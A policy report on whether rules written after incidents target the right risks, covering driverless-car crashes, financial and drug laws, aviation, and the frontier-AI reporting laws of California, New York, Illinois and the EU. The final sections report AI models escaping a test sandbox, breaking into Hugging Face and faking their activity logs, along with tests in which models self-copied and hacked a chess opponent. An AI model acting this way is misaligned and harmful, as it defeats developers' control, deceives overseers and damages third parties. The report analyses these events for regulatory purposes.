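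None of this changed what the rules covered. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and Waymo kept running driverless taxis on the same streets. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's call for the utilities commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. The city had asked for safety requirements before the crash, and the crash strengthened its case. But in March 2024 the commission let Waymo expand further.

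### Xiaomi in China, March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The most detailed public account came from the car's data, which Xiaomi released. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with its Level 2 motorway assistance on when it approached roadworks that had closed its lane. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds after that, at around 97 km/h.

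With a Level 2 system, the driver is responsible for watching the road, but Chinese carmakers had been advertising such systems as "intelligent driving", which suggested that the car could drive itself. On 16 April the industry ministry called in about 60 companies and told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" for driver assistance, not to test unfinished features on customers, and to stop sending out frequent software updates without proper checks.

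Most of this rule predated the crash, although it came only 18 days afterwards. On 28 February, a month before the crash, the ministry and China's market regulator had issued a notice against exaggerated claims and poorly controlled software updates. The April meeting was about applying that notice. The crash probably made the ministry stricter and more specific about forbidden words, but it probably did not prompt the ministry to regulate advertising or updates in the first place.

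In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update. The market regulator said the cars' motorway assistance might fail to recognise, warn of or respond to some extreme situations. In the same month the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. The standard would require cars to check that drivers were watching the road and had their hands on the wheel.

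Another standard, issued in February 2026, also applies from 2027 and requires car doors to have handles that open mechanically from inside and outside. Poor door handles are dangerous in any car, whether a person or software is driving. After the Anhui crash, people asked whether the students could have got out of the burning car, and they asked again after another fatal SU7 fire in October.

California took much longer to resolve a similar dispute about advertising. In 2022, its Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with names such as "Autopilot". The case ended in February 2026, when Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state by changing its marketing. In California, Tesla could contest the accusation before a judge, whereas the Chinese ministry could act on the whole industry at once.

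### Traffic tickets and school buses

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. The story spread widely, but the governor had signed a law to address this gap a year earlier. From July 2026, that law lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine of its own, and its effect depends on what the DMV does with the company's permit.

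The same law requires companies to move their cars out of an emergency area, or keep them away from it, within two minutes of an official request. San Francisco's fire department had complained for much of 2022 and 2023 about driverless cars blocking its crews. Most of these incidents were near misses, but there were many, and the department kept records.

Near misses also led to a recall. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. No child was hurt. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video showed a similar case in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. Cameras on the buses revealed the Austin cases, which fell outside the reporting order because it covers only crashes.

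In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that the company had contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation, but California did not suspend the company. The harm was much smaller than in the Cruise case, and Waymo, unlike Cruise, had not left out a central fact, so we cannot tell from these two cases which difference mattered more.

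In these cases too, attention was only loosely related to the severity of the harm. After a Waymo car killed a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, a city supervisor called for voters in each county to decide whether to allow driverless cars.

### Were these crashes typical?

The Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian, was unlike the company's earlier ones. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents during automated driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, mostly from behind. The test car hit something in only two. In one it struck a bent post, and in the other the operator had already taken over when it struck a parked car. A rule based on the most common event would have covered rear-end collisions but not collisions with pedestrians.

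A single crash is weak evidence of how often a company's vehicles cause harm. Cruise described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which is a rate of about 0.2 injuries per million miles. The standard method for counts of rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 1.1 injuries per million miles. The chance of at least one injury in five million miles would be only 2.5% at the lower rate, as would the chance of no more than one at the higher rate.

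American drivers injured about 68,000 pedestrians in 2023 over about 3.2 trillion miles, or about 0.02 injuries per million miles. Cruise's estimated rate is ten times higher, but its interval includes the national figure. The comparison is unfair to Cruise because national mileage includes motorways, where hardly anyone walks. The count therefore cannot show whether Cruise was more or less dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers.

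Waymo's cars have driven far enough to allow better estimates. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study of 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, they had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is less certain because such crashes were rare. The researchers work for Waymo, and they had to estimate how many minor injuries human drivers never report. But neither problem easily explains differences this large.

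Deaths are even harder to compare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. One company's good record is also weak evidence that another company's software is safe.

Average rates can hide failures that affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company paused its service. Few such events would appear in a table of injuries per million miles, but one could be serious during an earthquake or a fire.

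A single crash can be good evidence of a defect even though it doesn't show how often crashes happen. When a human driver makes a strange mistake, other drivers are no more likely to make it. But every Cruise car with the same software could have mistaken a person underneath it for a side collision. NHTSA could see that the software needed changing without knowing how often this would happen.

### Delay or leverage

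Critics of suspensions argue that they delay a technology that could prevent many deaths. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and those deaths rarely lead to suspensions. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the choice between allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they are nearly perfect. Allowing them early saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The result assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers at the start and improve with use.

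Stopping a small fleet has almost no immediate effect on road deaths. At the American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths over the five million miles that Cruise had driven, so even a perfect fleet would have prevented almost no deaths. If suspensions lead to more deaths, they do so mainly by discouraging investment or slowing development. That effect could be large, but it is much harder to measure. A hidden defect could also lead to more deaths by turning the public against safer companies.

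The case for suspension is that other penalties are often too small. Cruise's two federal fines came to $2 million, far less than GM had spent on the company. Losing the permit stopped the business and left Cruise to prove to the DMV that it had corrected the problems. The DMV did not have to prove in court that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, a question that five million miles of data could not have settled.

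In April 2025 the California DMV proposed powers to limit a fleet's size, speed or operating area without suspending the whole permit. When a company reports honestly and the software fault is known, such limits would do less damage to a useful technology than a complete stop. They would have worked less well in Cruise's case, because the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise's own reports to tell whether the restricted fleet was safe.

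## Do incident-driven rules target the right risks?

When California suspended Cruise, it stopped cars that shared a fault and left every other company's driverless cars on the road. We can judge how well a response like this is aimed by measuring how much of the danger it covers and how many harmless systems it also restricts.

### Coverage and precision

A rule's coverage is the share of expected harm that comes from systems inside its scope, and a rule with low coverage is under-inclusive. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of disaster can count as much as frequent minor losses. Precision is the share of systems inside the scope that carry the risk, and a rule with low precision is over-inclusive.

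The numbers in this example are invented. A government runs 1,000 computer systems. Fifty of them can seriously harm people, and these fifty cause all the expected harm, which is £100 million a year. One of them, a machine-learning program that wrongly stops people's benefits, causes a scandal. Lawmakers consider four rules.

| What the rule covers | Systems in scope | Risky systems in scope | Expected harm in scope | Coverage | Precision |
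|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program that failed | 1 | 1 | £4m | 4% | 100% |
| All machine-learning systems | 100 | 20 | £30m | 30% | 20% |
| All systems that decide on benefits | 160 | 40 | £85m | 85% | 25% |
| All 1,000 systems | 1,000 | 50 | £100m | 100% | 5% |

The rule on benefits beats the rule on machine learning on both measures, because most of the risky systems in this example are simple programs that decide on benefits. The choice between the benefits rule and the universal rule depends on what the duties cost. If they cost £100,000 per system and prevent half the harm in scope, the benefits rule costs £16 million a year and prevents £42.5 million of harm, while the universal rule costs £100 million and prevents £50 million.

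A rule can score well on both measures and still achieve nothing if the duties it imposes don't work. Precision also depends on how much danger a system must pose before it counts as risky. Estimating expected harm is the hardest part, because lawmakers often have little evidence beyond the failure in the news.

### How far one event should move an estimate

Statisticians have a standard way to revise an estimate of how often events happen, if the events are independent and occur at a steady average rate. They describe their initial belief about how often the events happen with a Gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*. This is roughly like having already seen *a* events in *b* years, so the starting estimate is *a*/*b* events a year. After *k* more events in *T* years, the estimate becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*).

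Suppose two regulators both think that a certain kind of failure happens once every ten years, or 0.10 times a year. One has little evidence (*a* = 1, *b* = 10) and the other has a lot (*a* = 10, *b* = 100). One failure then occurs in the next two years. The first regulator's estimate rises to 2/12, or 0.17 a year, and the second's to 11/102, or 0.11. Both are far below the rate of 0.5 a year observed over those two years. The first regulator should remain very unsure, since its 95% range runs from 0.02 to 0.46, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 for the second.

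A year without a failure is also evidence about a risk. Suppose the first regulator watches 20 unrelated risks and knows equally little about each. It should expect four failures in two years. If only one happens, its estimate for that risk rises from 0.1 to 0.17 failures a year, but its estimate for each of the other 19 falls to 0.08, and the total falls from 2 to 1.75. Lawmakers who look only at the risk in the news will think overall danger has risen, although the evidence suggests it is slightly lower than expected.

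A single event sometimes justifies a big change, because it may reveal a harm that nobody had thought of or a defect in thousands of copies of the same software. The formula assumes that the regulator already knows what kind of event to count.

How bad the events are also matters, especially when a few of them do much of the damage. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a regulator that receives reports about AI risks from ordinary users, organised testers and experts. They drew the potential damage from Pareto distributions, which allow for rare, enormous values. In a standard Pareto distribution with the shape they assumed for users' reports, the worst 1% of cases do about 5% of the damage. With the shape for experts' reports, the worst 1% do about 22%, and four in five cases do less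 damage than average. If real harms follow a similar pattern, the first publicised failure will probably make the risk look milder than it is.

A catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to the count. Suppose a regulator believes a disaster happens once in 1,000 years (*a* = 1, *b* = 1,000) and would kill a million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, and ten years without a disaster lower that only to about 990. The figure depends almost entirely on the starting guess, so people with different guesses can look at the same record and still disagree.

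The press also reports only some failures. If it picks up one in ten, two years of news contain only as much information as 0.2 years of complete records. The first regulator's estimate after one reported failure should then be 2/10.2, or 0.20, instead of 0.17. Nobody knows the actual share, and it changes. After a scandal, reporters look for similar cases, so the number of reported failures can rise while the harm stays the same.

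California's mandatory collision reports offer a rare chance to check news-based records against a better source. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the autonomous-vehicle cases in the AI Incident Database. The monthly totals were barely correlated (0.12). When the researchers used each record to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", the two matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the database because it also includes cases outside California and Teslas under human supervision. Still, someone relying on the news would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising.

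Regulators can distort the record themselves. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a regulator that handled the highest-priority reports first was better at reducing severe risks, but it could neglect widespread problems reported by ordinary users. Those users then had less reason to report, which made their problems look rarer. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to being ignored.

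### The argument over laws made in a crisis

Legal scholars have long argued about whether laws passed after a crisis are worse than other laws. Most of the argument is about American financial regulation.

Romano (2005) made the best-known case against incident-driven rules in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act requires independent audit committees, makes executives certify their companies' accounts, restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and bans company loans to executives. Romano argues that campaigners had wanted some of these measures long before Enron failed, and that those measures had little or nothing to do with its failure. Existing research suggested that they would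 not help investors much, but Congress ignored it. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose loans to executives, but the Senate adopted an amendment banning the loans without debating it.

This criticism describes Kingdon's policy window, which Romano cites, as a danger. But an old proposal is not necessarily bad, and may have had more scrutiny than one drafted in a week. The complaint about ignored research is more serious, although studies comparing companies that chose a practice with companies that did not cannot fully show what happens when the law requires it of everyone.

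Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) gives a psychological reason to distrust such laws. When people have strong feelings about an outcome, they think about how bad it would be and hardly about how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The experiment was small and nobody received a shock. But if voters react to disasters in the same way, they will not care whether the estimated risk has risen to 0.11 or 0.17, and politicians will have little reason to find out.

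Coffee (2012) gives the main reply in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. Banks are few, rich and well organised, while investors are numerous and scattered, so in normal times the banks usually win. A crisis changes this because politicians can then gain by organising the majority. On this view, if Congress waited for calm, it would probably pass no law at all.

In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) expects banks to recover their influence once the public loses interest. The paper traces this through the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them, and Congress later raised the size at which a bank comes under the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low, and that Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement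 for audits of internal controls cost small companies too much. But rules that are too strict have well-funded opponents who usually get them corrected, while rules that are too weak face no comparable opposition.

Romano wants Congress to include safeguards in emergency laws, such as a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. They would then have to look at the evidence in calmer conditions. But if Coffee is right, the organised minority wins in those conditions. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras had a sunset clause, and lapsed. Without any review, though, a mistake can stay in force for decades. Romano's later *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a "ratchet", in which each crisis adds rules and the accumulated rules work less and less well.

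The ratchet and Coffee's cycle can both be right, but only about different rules. Companies fought Sarbanes-Oxley's audits of internal controls and won concessions, while its requirement for independent audit committees survived. Evidence about whether the rules were worthwhile is harder to find. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, defended the law and thought it had improved how companies were run, but acknowledged that nobody yet had definitive data on costs and benefits.

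Coffee observes that no politician could have called for the repeal of investment-fund regulation after Bernard Madoff's fraud, but hardly anyone noticed when lobbyists tried to influence the definition of a systemically important bank. If rules last longer when the public remembers a villain, the rules that survive may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

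Outside finance, the American drug law of 1962 shows how far a law can go beyond the harm that prompted it. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. American law had required evidence of safety since 1938.

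Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a revised bill. It left out Kefauver's main measures on prices but required companies to prove, with controlled studies, that their drugs worked. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative. Other parts of the law fitted the thalidomide case better. The law required the FDA to approve a new drug before it went on sale, whereas previously a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. It also required the consent of trial participants in most cases, after American doctors had given patients thalidomide without always telling them it was experimental.

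The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 requirement to prove drugs effective had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half, and Peltzman estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines. Critics pointed out that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. In a 1978 comparison with Britain, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas still attributed part of the American decline to regulation.

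Peltzman also concluded that ineffective drugs cost patients little before 1962. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's review of drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the agency had ruled on most of the 3,443 products in the review and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

Whether the law targeted the right risk depends on which harm one counts. The requirement to prove effectiveness did little to prevent birth defects, but it did much more to protect patients from drugs that don't work, a harm that thalidomide had not revealed and that rarely makes news.

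### Investigation before regulation

Aviation is the usual example of a field that learns from accidents. Unlike in most of the AI cases, an investigation normally comes between the accident and the rule. Under international standards, its purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In many countries the investigators are independent of the regulator, as the NTSB is in the United States.

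Lupo describes James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which grew out of this work. Every safeguard has holes, such as a pilot who takes off without clearance, a tired controller, a badly matched crew or an understaffed control centre. An accident happens when the holes line up. A rule that closes only the most newsworthy hole leaves the rest open, and they can line up in a different way next time.

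Investigators can also find a cause that many accidents share. After several crashes in which crews and controllers misunderstood each other, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, introduced a six-level language proficiency scale and wanted pilots and controllers involved in international flights to reach at least level 4. A rule based on any one of those crashes might have covered only one airport or type of aircraft.

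Near misses give the same kind of warning as accidents, without the deaths. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach procedure, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the United States started a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots some protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes.

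In aviation, politicians can still act before investigators have finished, as Congress did after the explosion of TWA Flight 800. Aviation investigators also have advantages that most AI regulators lack. They have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and they know roughly how many flights there are, so they can calculate an accident rate.

### Deaths outside the scope

Fear of one danger can lead people to take on another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving the same distance is much more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the next 12 months with the pattern of the previous five years, and in 2006 estimated that about 1,600 more people had died than expected. That is about six times the number who died on the four hijacked planes.

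The estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway. Jenny Su and colleagues reported in 2009 that the increase came mainly from the north-eastern states, near the attacks. They suggested that stress and alcohol or drug use explained it better than a nationwide switch from flying to driving.

Gigerenzer's figure concerns the public's reaction, but Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon studied the effect of a rule, the requirement to screen all checked baggage by the end of 2002. They found that it reduced air passenger numbers by about 6%, and estimated that the switch to driving killed more than 100 people in the last three months of that year. Coverage and precision both exclude such deaths, because the rule causes them and they happen outside its scope.

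### Expert rankings and what American documents address

Nobody can calculate how much of the risk from AI the law covers, because that would require knowing the expected harm from every kind of system. Researchers have recently tried substitutes such as expert opinion, the research literature and recorded incidents.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks by the harm each might do within five years. The survey took place in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, and after each round the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked for the same 24 risks in 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The table combines the two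 studies. Its first five rows are the risks the experts considered most severe, and the last is the risk mentioned in the most documents.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
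| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13% | 25 |
| Attacks on AI systems themselves | 332 | 49% | 73 |

Concentration of power has the largest gap and, like other slow harms, is unlikely to produce a focusing event. But a lack of events cannot explain the whole pattern. Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than false information, even though false information from AI is an everyday problem and the catastrophes feared from dangerous capabilities have not happened.

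The comparison measures attention to risks rather than protection from them, because the 684 documents include bills that never became law and leave out general laws that also apply to AI. Hung and colleagues found the biggest mismatch between vulnerability and attention in finance. The experts gave finance the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud and scams mention finance. However, banks were already heavily regulated before the first AI bills.

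The researchers also used an AI model to classify the documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the wider project's results, warns that the model misapplied one category, "governance failure". MIT also says the model tended to find risks in documents that did not really cover them, so the true counts may be lower.

The experts' estimates are also an imperfect benchmark. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but the experts' ranking of the risks is probably more useful than their percentages. Their definition of a catastrophe is also very broad. It includes a million deaths, but also a $100 billion financial loss, which one very bad cyberattack might cause.

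State politicians appear to pay even less attention to the largest risks. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from AI committees in 18 states with academic and other works that list AI risks. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes appears in 48% of those works but in none of the state reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 57% of the works and 16% of the reports. The committees were more interested in systems that work worse for some groups of people, which half of the reports mention, compared with 17% of the works.

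One would expect this if politicians concentrated on harms that had already happened, since biased systems had been in the news for years. But committees that mostly wanted to use AI in their own agencies would also have had good reason to worry about bias. The reports are not laws, and the number of researchers who list a risk does not measure how likely it is.

A third way to test the rules is to compare them with recorded incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the AI risks that companies disclosed to investors, so it tests disclosures and not the scope of AI laws. It covers only companies registered with the US securities regulator, which excludes OpenAI, although the data link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet. Investor disclosure rules were not meant as AI safety rules, and whether they cover a company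 here depends on how it raises money. The incidents come from the press, so even a perfect match with the law would show only that lawmakers and journalists had noticed the same things.

### Scoring the earlier cases

Responses to earlier failures can also be roughly compared by coverage and precision. The scores below are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down a step. The Apple Card case is missing because it led to no identifiable rule.

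| Response | Harm to be prevented | Coverage (judgement) | Precision (judgement) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification systems | Sexualised fake images of real people | Medium | High | Reaches undressing apps and poorly protected chatbots, but not bikini pictures |
| EU high-risk entry on public benefits | Wrongful benefit decisions by computer | Medium | Medium | Covers the Dutch risk model but not Robodebt |
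| Framework proposed after Robodebt, not yet law | Wrongful government decisions by computer | High | Low | Includes simple programs, and many trivial decisions |
| Detroit's face recognition rules | Wrongful arrests in Detroit after a face search | High | High | Apply to every search, and any search can return an innocent person |
| EU ban on scraping faces | Misuse of face databases built from scraped pictures | Low | High | May not stop police from searching an existing database |
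| Pennsylvania's testing guidance after the Uber crash | Injuries from test vehicles in the state | Medium | Medium | All testing companies applied for permits, but the guidance was voluntary |
| California's suspension of Cruise | Injuries from driverless cars in the state | Low | High | Stopped one company, whose cars shared the fault |

These scores depend heavily on which harm is counted. Detroit's coverage is high only because the table counts arrests in Detroit. It would be close to zero if the table counted wrongful arrests across the United States. The EU's entry on benefits would probably have existed without the Dutch scandal, so its score is weak evidence about incident-driven rules.

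Several of the narrower responses score high on precision partly because of how precision is defined. If a rule covers only systems that closely resemble the one that failed, most of those systems are likely to carry the same risk. The framework proposed after Robodebt has the opposite scores because the Royal Commission did not limit its recommendation to programs that average people's income.

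## Frontier AI rules written before an incident, and how they met the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

Most of the rules scored above followed a failure that lawmakers could study. California, New York, Illinois and the EU wrote their rules on frontier models before any such model had caused the kind of disaster they feared. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. All four had passed their laws by then, but it was unclear whether any of the laws required a report of the breach.

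### Drafting without a case to copy

California started with a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025. Three months later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

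Legislators had no disaster to examine, so they relied partly on experiments. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing for a hearing that September, describes a test in which a model due for replacement copied its code to the computer meant for its successor. In another test, models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program. The committee acknowledged that this behavior had occurred in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. Legislators also borrowed from SB 1047 and the EU AI Act.

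The experts' report argued that governments can act on a foreseeable risk before the harm occurs. One of its examples was a nuclear weapon, whose destructive power people could predict without seeing one explode. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody can calculate how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, as physicists could with the force of a bomb.

The report's comparison with tobacco is a better argument for a reporting duty. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and AI developers also know far more about their products than anyone else. Officials can accept this argument without thinking a catastrophe is likely, as long as they believe companies hold information the public needs. The experts recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also wanted oversight of internal testing, because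 a capable model might learn to get around safety controls before release.

Acting early also carries a risk. The committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, which warns that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. SB 53 limits the harm a mistaken rule could do by mostly requiring disclosure, and it does not forbid anyone to release a model.

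The EU originally drafted its AI Act for systems with a particular purpose, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The release was highly publicised but was not a failure, so it gave legislators no example of a serious incident with such a model.

The table compares the four reporting duties. The New York details come mainly from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White. The Illinois details come mainly from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

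| Law | Training computation | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | Signed or adopted | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
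| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

In California and Illinois, a developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

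The rules use training computation as a rough proxy for danger, and the EU's threshold is one-tenth of the states'. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to report serious incidents to the EU but not to the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

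### Four kinds of critical safety incident

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three states require developers to report any "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. The definition relies on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

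The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

California's legislators first wrote a wider definition. The table compares the bill of 8 July 2025, as described in the committee's July analysis, with the law Newsom signed. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does.

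| Kind of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Reportable if harm results, with a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion | Reportable if harm results, with a threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion |
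| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Reportable unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit this | Reportable on the same terms, but only if it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

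Under the final text, deception is the only kind of incident a developer must report before any harm has occurred. A developer whose model weights were stolen, even by a foreign government, would not have to tell California unless someone died or was injured.

Two less obvious changes narrowed the law. The July bill counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered a series of related attacks, but the final law counts only damage from a single incident. The July bill also covered every general-purpose model of a large developer, while the final law's reporting duty covers only models above the computation threshold. The change from 100 people to 50, however, made the law slightly broader.

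According to the committee's September analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. This roughly fits John Coffee's argument about financial regulation that a well-organised industry usually does best when no crisis has aroused the public. But Governor Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener told KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked hard to write one Newsom would sign.

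New York also narrowed its definition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Illinois then used the same template, and its governor signed the resulting bill ten days before the breach became public.

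### The breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible and had left the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Only California and the EU had reporting duties in force at the time. But New York and Illinois will apply California's definition from January 2027, so a similar breach would raise the same doubts there.

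### Applying California's definition

The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, so neither covers the breach, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense.

The clause on catastrophic risk fits the conduct well, because the models carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed and evaded their developer's control. California also counts damage to intangible property, which could include data. But a breach that cost its victim $5 million would reach only 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold. A developer whose models caused 300 unrelated breaches of that size would be responsible for $1.5 billion in damage, but would not have to report any of them under this clause.

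The remaining clause covers deception, and an incident has to meet every part of it. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, since they might simply have used every available means to finish their task. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the local news site Mission Local. This finding makes deception much easier to establish.

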